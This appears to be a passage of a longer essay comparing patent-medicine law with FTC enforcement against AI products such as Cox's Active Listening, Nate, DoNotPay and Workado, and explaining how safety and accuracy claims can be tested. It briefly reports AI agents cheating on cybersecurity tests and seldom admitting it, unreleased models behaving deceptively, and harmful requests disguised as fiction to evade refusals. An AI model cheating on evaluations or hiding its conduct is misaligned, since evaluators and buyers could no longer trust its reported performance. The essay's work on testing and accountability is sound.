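Save the Baby was a mixture for croup, coughs and sore throats. Parents rubbed it hot on a child's chest or gave it by the spoonful. Nobody at trial disputed that it contained roughly 70% lard, 15% camphor and other volatile oils, 10% Canada balsam (a kind of turpentine) and 6% alcohol. The government alleged that none of these ingredients, alone or combined, could produce the effects the makers claimed.

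The government's own witnesses did much to weaken its case. Every expert agreed that the mixture drew blood to the skin and gave off soothing fumes. One of the government's doctors testified that mothers had asked his permission to use it and that he had agreed. He described such preparations as "a soothing treatment, not as a curative treatment", but the judge gave the distinction little weight, reasoning that hardly any medicine cured a disease outright and that the dictionary definition of "curative" included anything that tended to help. The doctors who testified for the maker were more favorable. One called it "an unusually nice preparation" and particularly liked that it contained lard. Another had used it on his own children for fourteen years.

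The label also helped the makers. They never promised a cure, and for influenza and pneumonia they advised parents to call a doctor and use the mixture while they waited. The government's lawyers hurt their own case by telling the court that the carton read "an infallible croup mixture" when the word was "invaluable". In *United States v. 23 7/12 Dozen Bottles* (1930), the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut concluded that every ingredient had some value for the ailments named, dismissed the case and ordered the bottles returned. The judge found the claims true and so did not need to determine what the makers believed.

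The testimony was thin evidence that the mixture worked. No witness described a comparison between children who got Save the Baby and children who got warm lard. When counsel asked one of the maker's own doctors about pneumonia, he answered that the mixture could do no harm, and that pneumonia was "a self-limiting disease". Adams uses the same point, that some diseases clear up on their own, to explain worthless testimonials, but the doctor offered it in defence of the product. The court reasoned that because doctors used each ingredient, the mixture helped with each disease. That may well be right for a blocked nose, but it is much more doubtful for pneumonia.

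### AI that was not there

The clearest cases against sellers of AI resemble the case against Stanley, whose product lacked the snake oil it was named for. From 2023 Cox Media Group, an American media company, sold small businesses a marketing service called Active Listening. The company said AI would pick out likely customers from conversations overheard by people's phones, televisions and smart speakers. It wrote on its website, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI".

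The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, investigated the service and alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, that it used no voice data. Cox bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. It had offered territories with a radius of 10 or 20 miles, but the lists covered people all over the country.

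The FTC did not have to measure whether the advertising worked. A service that doesn't listen to conversations cannot identify people by what they say, so if the claim about the contents was false, the claim about the effect was too. The FTC added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting people's conversations without proper consent would itself have broken the law.

Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and two smaller marketing firms $25,000 each, a total of $930,000 for customers who had bought the service. The FTC announced the final orders on 27 August 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes orders with Cox, two other firms* (2026). Cox neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision*. When one of Cox's sales presentations came to light in 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that "active listening" was a fancy name for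 ordinary ad targeting and that the sales team had got carried away by its own metaphor.

The case of Nate, a shopping app, led to criminal charges. Its founder, Albert Saniger, marketed it as an AI that could complete a purchase on any online shop with one tap. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced that a grand jury had indicted him for defrauding investors, who had put in more than $40 million (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. Morris (2025) also mentions workers in Romania (*The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app*). According to the indictment, the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero" (Inside Retail, *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead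 of AI*). This account rests on the prosecutors' allegations.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, filed a civil case against Saniger at the same time, according to Digital Money Box's *Feds, SEC charge app maker with fraud*. Securities law suits such cases because the people who lose most when a company's AI doesn't exist are often those who bought its shares. Nate's customers may have had little to complain about, since if they wanted a pair of shoes, somebody in Manila or Bucharest ordered it for them.

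Juries have convicted sellers of technology that did not exist. In August 2026 a jury found that the founder of a cryptocurrency start-up had lied to investors by saying its automatic trading platform was operating. His co-founder testified against him, as Law360 reported in *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*. Another jury convicted a businessman over a $24 million Ponzi scheme built on a promised "AI supercomputer", according to Tom's Hardware's *Crypto bro faces 280 years in prison for defrauding investors*.

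Intent is seldom hard to prove in cases like these, because a man who hires a call centre to do his software's work knows that the software isn't doing it. But someone who says that a hiring tool finds better employees, or that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, may be wrong and sincere. The Sherley Amendment was weak against sincere false claims, and an AI law that required proof of deceit would be too. By Hughes's reasoning about states of mind, the law would still cover the worst cases, such as a company that says it is confident in a product that is failing the company's own tests.

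A chemist could buy Stanley's liniment and find the mineral oil in it, but an AI service usually runs on the seller's own computers, so the customer receives only its output. Someone who bought Active Listening got a list of addresses, and someone who used Nate got a parcel. Investigators have to prove what the service consists of from invoices, internal messages and former employees, so a seller with a small, loyal staff is harder to catch.

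### Why a model's weights are not a list of ingredients

Suppose an investigator gained access and found a real AI model. The closest thing it has to ingredients is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A large model may have hundreds of billions of them, and some developers publish them all. From the weights, the investigator could confirm that a model exists, learn how big it is, and perhaps tell whether the company had copied it from a rival. Those facts would help in checking claims about the product's composition, but they would settle very little about what the model does.

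A doctor who concludes from a chemist's report that mineral oil cannot cure paralysis is relying on what people already know about mineral oil. They have studied it for a long time, and it behaves in much the same way from one bottle to the next. There is no similar body of knowledge about an individual weight in a language model. A weight of 0.02 does nothing by itself, and its effect depends on the numbers around it and on the words the user has typed.

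A toy example shows how weights produce behaviour and why reading them is hard. A unit in a chatbot adds two signals, each either 0 or 1, and the chatbot refuses to answer if the total passes a threshold. One signal means that the question is about poison, and the other means that the user seems to want to hurt somebody. With the threshold at 1.5, the chatbot refuses only when both signals are on. With the threshold at 0.5, either signal is enough, so the chatbot also refuses to help a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

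This unit's behaviour is easy to predict only because its signals came with labels. In a real model, most units receive their signals from other units, across many layers, and training does not label those signals. Researchers can work out what some of the internal patterns stand for and can connect some of them to behaviour such as refusing a request. They cannot yet predict from the weights how a model will respond to everything people might ask.

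Weights also have no equivalent of an inert ingredient. A chemist's list of ingredients could rule out a claim, as with a pneumonia cure made of petroleum jelly. An investigator can likewise rule out a claim about an AI product if it contains no model, as with Nate, or only a few hand-written rules. This is rarely possible with a large model. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests can have the same design and number of weights as one trained to comply. The same weights can also behave differently if the company running them changes its instructions or filter.

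An accurate label does not prove that a product is safe either. Radithor, a drink sold as a treatment for impotence and dozens of diseases, contained radium and killed the prominent businessman Eben Byers. The FDA notes that it was legal under the 1906 Act because its maker had accurately labelled it as radioactive water.

AI developers often describe safety by listing ingredients: an input filter, training to refuse, and an output monitor. The list may be true, and respectable companies may use every item on it. Save the Baby won its case on much the same reasoning. But a filter can miss a request put in an unusual form, and a monitor trained on the same examples may miss it too. To learn whether the combination stops a determined user, somebody has to test the product's behaviour by sending it the requests it is supposed to refuse.

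## From proving fraud to requiring evidence

Under the 1906 Act, officials who challenged a promised cure had to show, at the government's expense, that the remedy did not work and, after 1912, that the seller knew it. American advertising law now puts most of that work on the seller. Anyone who advertises an objective claim must already have adequate evidence for it, a requirement called substantiation. A seller without the evidence breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

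### How the burden moved to the seller

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it gave the agency power over "unfair methods of competition", which protected rival businesses better than customers. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled against the FTC in its case against the maker of Marmola, a weight-loss remedy, because the agency had not shown that Marmola's advertisements hurt any competitor. The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 removed this obstacle by adding "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It also added sections on false advertisements for food, drugs, devices and cosmetics, so federal law now covered claims in newspaper advertisements, which the 1906 Act had not.

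Section 5 does not depend on the seller's state of mind. In a policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) reduced decades of decisions to three elements: the seller's statement or omission must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the statement or omission must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The agency doesn't have to find anyone who was actually misled. Under this test, the maker of Banbar, the useless diabetes remedy, could have fully believed in it and still lost.

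The FTC still had to prove that a claim was misleading, and for a medicine that could require clinical trials. It avoided this problem in a case against Pfizer, which had advertised that its product Un-Burn eliminated the pain of sunburned skin. According to Quimbee's *In re Pfizer, Inc*, a summary for law students, the FTC argued that Pfizer had no scientific basis for the claim and had misleadingly implied that it did. In its 1972 decision, the Commission held that advertising a claim without a "reasonable basis" breaks section 5, whether or not the product works. It dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but the rule remained in force.

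In its later policy statement on substantiation, the FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has good grounds for it. People would rely less on an advertisement if they knew the seller was guessing. A seller who guesses therefore misleads them about the evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true.

The FTC has to establish that the evidence was missing or inadequate, but it can demand to see what the company has. In the 1970s it sent similar demands to many firms in an industry at once and publicised them. It later concluded that these "rounds" were expensive for everyone and achieved little more than individual inquiries. Since the 1980s its policy has been to ask companies one by one, usually in private. It does this by an informal letter or, if necessary, a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena.

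The Sherley Amendment had favoured makers who never tested their remedies. The substantiation requirement makes them easy to catch, because they have no evidence to provide when the FTC asks for it.

### "Tests prove", "invaluable" and other wordings

The evidence a seller needs depends partly on the wording of the claim. If an advertisement uses a phrase such as "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects the company to have at least the support it advertises. A company that writes "independent tests show" must have independent tests, even if its own staff has done a careful study.

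Lawyers call claims like these establishment claims. For a claim that mentions no proof, the standard is more flexible, and the FTC weighs six factors, often called the Pfizer factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. According to a guide from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2024), the last factor usually matters most, and health claims may require well-controlled studies on people. Under that standard, grateful letters from customers would have been very weak evidence.

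Some claims need no evidence because courts treat them as puffery. In *On Puffery*, Tushnet (2019) quotes a federal appeals court's description of two kinds: boasts so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on them, and claims of superiority so vague that they amount to opinion. The description of Lee's Save the Baby, a croup mixture, as "invaluable" would probably have qualified as puffery.

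The puffery defence has limits. A seller of television antennas told the FTC that "electronic miracle" was puffery. The Commission acknowledged that people use "miracle" loosely, but decided that, alongside the seller's other exaggerated claims, the phrase would make buyers more inclined to believe the antenna was superior. A seller is also liable for an opinion that it does not honestly hold, or that a reasonable person would take as a statement of fact. Justice Hughes had made a similar point in 1916 about sellers who professed faith in remedies they knew to be useless.

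The FTC is also more cautious about suing over cheap products, such as soap, that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since sellers of such goods want customers to come back. By the same reasoning, false claims about a chatbot's safety are worth its time, because users can't easily check them.

### "Our model blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests"

Suppose a developer puts that sentence on its website. The example is invented, but it is close enough to real safety claims to show how the rule would work.

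The sentence doesn't specify whose requests the model blocks. The developer may mean that its staff wrote 10,000 test requests and the model refused 9,990 of them. A parent may take it to cover whatever a curious fourteen-year-old might type, and a company's security officer may take it to cover requests from someone working patiently to get around the safeguards. When an advertisement has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. The developer therefore needs evidence for each of these readings, unless it rewords the sentence to exclude some.

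Readers would probably assume that a figure as precise as 99.9% came from a test the developer had run, so the FTC could treat the sentence as an establishment claim even though it never uses the word "test."

The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, and gives children, the terminally ill and doctors as examples. A claim on a page for parents would be judged by how a reasonable parent understands it. The developer could defend a narrower reading in a sales document for security engineers, who know to ask what was in the test.

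Materiality would hardly be in dispute, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material.

That leaves the evidence. The six factors mostly favour a demanding standard, although the one that usually matters most is the hardest to apply.

| Factor | How it applies to the 99.9% claim |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A precise figure about safety, which only measurement can support |
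| Product | A chatbot whose users cannot check the figure themselves |
| Consequences if false | Buyers may drop other precautions, and someone may get help with a poison or a weapon |
| Benefits if true | Buyers can pick a safer product, so a standard that no developer could meet would do harm |
| Cost of evidence | Low for thousands of automated requests, much higher for skilled people trying to defeat the safeguards |
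| What experts consider reasonable | Unsettled; AI testers have no convention as firm as the controlled trial in medicine |

Suppose the developer did run its test of 10,000 requests. The tester asked bluntly for something dangerous in 9,900 of them and disguised the request in the other 100, for instance as a scene in a novel. The model refused every blunt request and 90 of the disguised ones, so it scored 9,990 out of 10,000, or 99.9%. Yet a person who always disguises the request succeeds one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The test gives the parent some reassurance, provided that teenagers mostly ask bluntly, but it gives the security officer almost none.

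The figure is a little optimistic even if the mix of requests is realistic. Ten failures in 10,000 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 17 in 10,000. Sending more requests would make the figure more precise, but it is harder to choose a representative mix when the people who worry the security officer keep finding new ways to disguise their requests.

A model can also reach 99.9% by refusing nearly everything, including harmless questions. An advertisement that leaves this out might be misleading. A developer that updates its model every few weeks may have evidence only for a version it no longer sells.

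If the developer has no evidence, it violated section 5 the day it published the claim. The FTC would not have to test the chatbot or show that anyone at the company doubted the figure. If the company then runs a good test and finds that the model blocks 99.95%, it has still violated the law. The FTC may consider the late result when deciding whether to sue or how broad an order should be, but it will not let a company replace inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence produced after the advertisement.

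### A robot lawyer, an unbiased camera and a weapons scanner

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply. It quoted its chair at the time, Lina Khan, as saying there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". One of the cases was against DoNotPay, an online subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer".

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had neither tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer when it wrote legal documents and gave advice, nor hired attorneys to check the service's legal features. The company could have run a simple test by paying a few lawyers to mark a mix of its documents and lawyers' documents without telling them which were which. Instead, its website offered a testimonial, quoting the Los Angeles Times as finding the robot "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer. As Gizmodo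 reported from the complaint, the words came from a Los Angeles Times site where high school students post their own articles.

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The settlement was a consent order, which binds a company's future conduct, and DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

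The notice to subscribers may matter more than it seems, because false beliefs can outlast the advertisements that caused them. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, the FTC (1981) recorded expert testimony that people remember an advertisement's specific points for three to nine months, but that their general belief in the product can last much longer.

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software that another company built into home security systems. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that it had no evidence for the first claim and that the second was false or misleading. *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, noted that test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the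 US standards agency, undermined the company's claims. IntelliVision also made a claim about the software's composition, saying it had been trained on millions of faces. According to the complaint, the company had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

No amount of testing could have proved "zero bias", because a test can at best show that the difference in error rates between two groups is probably smaller than some figure. A developer that says its chatbot "never" gives dangerous advice has the same problem. Both companies would do better to publish the measured figure and explain how they got it.

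The FTC's final order of January 2025 bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to being fooled by a photograph unless the company has "competent and reliable testing" to support them. The order lasts 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. When the FTC proposed it, each violation of such an order carried a penalty of up to $51,744.

Evolv's customers included schools. Its scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to pick out weapons as people walk through. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the company promised the scanners would detect weapons, ignore laptops and water bottles, outperform ordinary metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%.

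MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Evolv Technologies Over Alleged False Claims About AI Security Scanners* reports, citing the complaint, that a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife later used in a stabbing, and that the false alarm rate reached 50% after the school raised the scanner's sensitivity. Evolv may well have been able to show that its scanners caught most weapons at one setting and ignored most laptops at another, but the schools needed both at the same setting. A developer could make the same mistake with a chatbot by measuring dangerous answers under strict settings and helpfulness under loose ones.

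Evolv agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which was submitted to a federal court in Massachusetts in November 2024. The order banned unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. For a school locked into a multiyear contract, the right to cancel was probably more useful than a small refund.

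The FTC seldom relied on missing evidence alone. In the Evolv case it could point to a stabbing, and in the IntelliVision case to government test results. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first charge against Evolv as covering both "false and unsubstantiated" claims. DoNotPay comes closest to a case about an untested product, although Ferguson called its advice "wholly inadequate". The FTC has also acted against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. In its 2026 case against Cox Media Group, the FTC hardly needed the rule requiring evidence, because it alleged that the central claim was untrue and that the company's Active Listening service did not listen to anyone.

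None of these companies builds leading AI models, but the cases suggest that the rule can survive a change of government. Ferguson, a Republican who now chairs the FTC, supported the settlements with DoNotPay and Evolv. In a statement on DoNotPay, he wrote that the agency was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as every industry and was not regulating AI as such.

Ferguson dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, an AI writing tool that people could use to produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for what customers might do with a general tool (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). The FTC later cancelled the order under his leadership. The case against Rytr did not depend on what it had claimed about its product, so the reversal did not change the requirement that companies have evidence for their claims.

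### Business customers, technical reports and free chatbots

Many AI developers earn much of their money from business customers, but section 5 still covers their claims. The FTC brought cases against Evolv, which sold to schools, and IntelliVision, which supplied a maker of security products. The standard does change when the buyer is a professional. The FTC would judge an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know, and a bank's technical staff would find it harder to complain that they had taken "99.9%" at face value. The FTC may never see a claim that a salesman makes only in a private presentation.

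Technical reports are a bigger gap, because developers often publish their most detailed safety figures in the reports that accompany a new model, and the FTC can regulate only commercial speech (FTC, 2016). To decide whether speech is commercial, the agency starts from its 1988 decision about an essay-like advertisement that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had published about a study of heart disease. The factors it considered included whether the company had paid for the space, whether the text promoted a product and described its qualities, and whether the company had an economic motive.

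A safety report would meet some of these tests and fail others. It names a product, describes how the product behaves and often comes out on the day the product goes on sale. But it may also contain real research, including results that embarrass the company, and nobody buys advertising space for it. A developer could reasonably argue that the report is scientific speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly. That argument would be much weaker once the sales page repeated the 99.9% figure. Explaining in the report that the figure came from mostly blunt requests might not help if the sales page left that out, because the FTC's position is that accurate details in the text may not cure a false headline. A developer could still put the figure only in the report and rely on journalists to spread it.

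A claim about a chatbot can be material even if the user doesn't pay, because the FTC's guidance for businesses describes a material claim as one that is important to a decision to "buy or use" a product. Someone who asks a free chatbot about drug doses because its maker called it safe has relied on that claim as much as any subscriber. The remedy is more difficult, since there is no payment to refund.

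"Safe" is the hardest word to judge because it can make different kinds of claims. "Our safest model yet" compares a model with its predecessors, and a developer could support it by running the same tests on all of them. "Safe for teenagers" sounds like a factual claim about what will happen to teenagers who use the product. "We take safety seriously" is close to a company's opinion of itself, and the FTC would struggle to challenge it unless internal documents showed that nobody at the company believed it.

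Sellers can therefore reduce the evidence they need by promising less. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 24 experts about chatbots that people use for emotional support. It distinguishes tools that guarantee specific relief, like an over-the-counter drug, from those that offer general well-being and guarantee little, like a nutritional supplement. The FDA strictly regulates tools meant to treat mental illness, which count as medical devices, while the FTC regulates non-medical tools relatively lightly. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, closed while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency had not worked out how to assess it and partly because newer chatbots that never sought approval were competing with it.

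Some experts considered a tool responsible if it promised little and posed little risk, and others disagreed. But a vague promise does not make a product less risky. Seriously ill people will use a chatbot even if its maker advertises it only for "wellness", just as Stanley's customers would have rubbed the same petroleum on their joints even if he had dropped the word "cure".

Courts applying state law may answer the question about "safe" before the FTC does. On 14 October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

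### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

On the same day, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, as part of an investigation it had opened that summer. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased AI models had broken into websites or behaved deceptively during tests.

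*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Anyone checking whether a company could substantiate its safety claims would want the same combination, to compare what the company told customers in its marketing with what its internal records show it knew at the time.

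The FTC has not publicly accused either company of making an unsupported claim, so this is not a substantiation case. An incident during a test doesn't prove that an advertisement was false, particularly when the model was not yet on sale and the incident harmed someone else's website. The FTC could also treat careless testing as an unfair practice, which doesn't require a false statement. But Ferguson argued in his Rytr dissent that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid.

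Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC went further on 26 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency would not name them. Anthropic, which was pitching its shares to investors that day, had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that the government was likely to keep giving it disproportionate scrutiny.

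According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), the investigation also covers METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator's records could be useful evidence of what a developer knew about its own product, but they would not settle a case on their own. Under the FTC's substantiation policy, approval from an industry's self-regulatory body does not automatically protect a company, and the FTC would presumably be at least as cautious about a private evaluator.

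Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could also enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September. If a company publicly promises a precaution and doesn't take it, the promise itself may be deceptive. Such a case would be fairly easy to prove from documents, because the company either took the precaution or didn't.

Documents are less decisive when the claim is about how a model behaves. A developer that had tested its model in good faith on 9,900 blunt requests and 100 disguised ones could give the FTC extensive records showing a score of 99.9%. To find out how the model responds to someone who uses only disguised requests, the FTC would need somebody to test it that way.

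## Testing an AI product that anyone can buy

The FTC needs a legal demand to see a company's internal records, but anyone can buy and test a product that is on public sale. In April 2025 the agency relied on such a test in its complaint against Workado, which sold an AI Content Detector meant to tell whether a person or a program had written a text. Workado advertised the detector as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, and an FTC official said it "did no better than a coin toss". The agency approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*.

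Checking a figure like 98% takes roughly the same steps the chemists followed with Stanley's liniment, though most of them are harder with software. The tester must decide what the label means, get the product, choose and run a test, score the results and allow for error.

### What "98% accurate" means

An AI-text detector can miss text that AI wrote or label a person's writing as AI-generated. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of mistake, and it depends on the mix of texts in the test. A useless detector that answers "human" every time is 98% accurate when people wrote 98 of the 100 texts, but only 50% accurate when half the texts are human and half are AI-generated.

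The meaning of the 53% figure also depends on which texts were tested. If half were written by AI and half by people, the comparison with a coin toss is fair. If AI wrote all of them, the detector missed nearly half, and the test doesn't measure how often it flags human writing as AI. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) suggests the second reading, since its description of the complaint refers to accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text. The advertised figure looks badly wrong either way, but a teacher deciding whether to confront a student needs to know how often the detector makes false accusations.

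The tester also has to decide which AI-generated text to include in the test. Workado claimed that its detector could recognise the output of chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, according to CyberScoop. It also offered a professional version of its software that would "transform AI text into undetectable AI content". If that worked as advertised, the detector could not be 98% accurate on text transformed this way.

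Chemists testing a drug listed in the United States Pharmacopoeia, a book of drug standards, had less to argue about because the 1906 Act made the book's own test decisive. AI testers have no equivalent book, so they should write down what they intend to measure before they start. For Workado, that might be the share of AI-written blog posts that its detector catches and the share of human-written posts that it wrongly flags.

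### Getting hold of what was sold

A chemist could buy a bottle of Stanley's liniment, analyse half of it and keep the other half for anyone who disputed the result, but a subscriber to an online AI service keeps only the answers. The company can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name, add a filter, or rewrite the hidden instructions it sends to the model with each question. If a newspaper finds a fault in March and the company quietly fixes it in April, a second tester will fail to reproduce the fault, and customers who relied on the March version will have trouble showing what they bought.

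The nearest substitute for saving half the bottle to test later is a record of the date, the version, the settings, and every question and answer. The company should keep one too. The FTC's order requires Workado to retain any evidence it uses to support claims about how well its products work.

In Workado's case, a tester might have been able to save a copy of the model itself. CyberScoop quotes the FTC's allegation that the company "did not build, train or finetune" the model behind its detector, but took it from Hugging Face, a public website where people share AI models. Anyone can keep a copy of a public model for as long as they like. Two laboratories can confirm that their copies match by comparing a short code computed from each file, which changes if even one number in the file does. The saved model might still give different results from the product, because Workado could have processed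 the text or adjusted the score on its own website. The tester would have to run some of the same passages through the website and see whether the verdicts matched.

Researchers sometimes test a version of an AI product that the public cannot buy. The AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network. It ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not describe the models as the public gets them. This is a sensible way to learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but it could not show that an advertisement for the public version was false. Tests like this also depend on the developer's permission, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether such arrangements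 will create meaningful oversight.

### Choosing the questions

Workado said it had developed its detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to Inside Global Tech's account of the complaint, the model was trained only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT-generated text. A test on academic abstracts might therefore have supported the 98% claim, but the relevant test used the kind of text that Workado's customers were checking.

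A tester could assemble such a set from blog posts, reviews and news articles. The tester might use only those published before chatbots became common, to be sure that people wrote them, and then have several chatbots write about the same subjects.

Old articles bring a different problem, because a model may already have been trained on them. Developers train models on enormous collections of text from the internet, which may include anything that has been online for years, even published test questions and their answers. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 70% of the questions in an exam, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the exam, an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions. It will score 79%, because it will get all of the memorised questions right and 70% of the rest. A customer who gives it new questions of similar difficulty can expect it to get about 70% right.

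Chemical tests have had a similar problem. Dishonest dairy suppliers in China added melamine to watered-down milk because the standard protein test measured nitrogen, and melamine contains a lot of it. The suppliers cheated deliberately, but an AI developer can contaminate its model with test questions by accident.

Testers can write fresh questions or keep their questions secret. If the questions are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they were fair, and the company whose product failed cannot repeat the test. Secrecy is also incomplete when a model runs only on the developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there.

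An AI system with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination," meaning that the system solves a task using information it would not have in the real situation the test is meant to imitate.

### Running and scoring the test

A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Small changes in the question's wording can also change the answer. A tester who asks each question once, in one form, may mistake luck for ability, and one who tries ten wordings and reports only the worst result will make almost any product look bad. A fair tester chooses the wordings and the number of repeats in advance and reports every run.

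Scoring a detector is easy because the tester knows who wrote each text. It is much harder to score an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a flaw in a program. Testers often use software to check whether the agent reached the goal, but an agent can pass that check without doing the job.

The AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It counted an agent as cheating if the agent went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited, and it used another AI model to review the records of each agent's actions. All five models it tested cheated at least sometimes. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news article. Asking the models wasn't a reliable way to detect cheating, because they admitted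 wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The institute treats its figures as lower bounds, since the monitoring model may have missed some cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its own search for cheating, which used an automated tool and had people confirm what it found. If nobody reads the records, a product can get credit for tasks it never performed, and an advertisement that quotes the score will be wrong even if the developer reported it honestly.

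### How many items

A test of 100 texts would have been enough to show that Workado's claim of 98% accuracy was false. A detector that was 98% accurate on the kind of text tested would make about two mistakes, and the chance of ten or more would be below one in 10,000. A detector that was 53% accurate would make about 47. Even six texts would usually be enough. A tester who rejected the 98% claim after two or more mistakes in six would reject a true claim less than 1% of the time and would catch a 53% detector about 86% of the time.

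Small exaggerations are much harder to catch. Suppose the true figure is 96%. On 100 texts, a detector that deserves its 98% will still make four or more mistakes about one time in seven, so a score of 96 proves little. The tester needs enough texts to keep two risks low. One is the risk of rejecting a true claim, which statisticians commonly set at 5%. The other is the risk of missing a false one, commonly set at 20%, which gives the test 80% "power". For a test that looks only for accuracy below the advertised figure, the usual approximation is:

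n = [(1.645 × √(0.98 × 0.02) + 0.842 × √(0.96 × 0.04)) ÷ (0.98 − 0.96)]² ≈ 390

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 20% risks. The square roots measure how much the result of a single text varies if the true accuracy is 98% or 96%. With 390 texts, the tester expects about 8 mistakes if the claim of 98% is true and about 16 if the accuracy is only 96%, and can set the cutoff at 13.

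Telling 98% accuracy from 97% takes about 1,400 texts, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. A regulator would rarely run a test that large, since few customers would have chosen differently had Workado advertised 97%, and it's hard to imagine the FTC suing over the difference.

The formula also assumes that the texts are independent and resemble those customers check. Fifty paragraphs from one blogger are closer to one independent test than to fifty, because a detector that misclassifies one paragraph because of her style will probably misclassify the rest. No number of academic abstracts would have shown how accurate the detector was on blog posts.

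### "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations"

An early test of this kind examined software for lawyers. Language models sometimes make up facts, a fault known as hallucination, and several lawyers had got into trouble for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers then began to sell AI research tools that search a database of real legal documents and have a language model write an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said this method cut hallucinations in its Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

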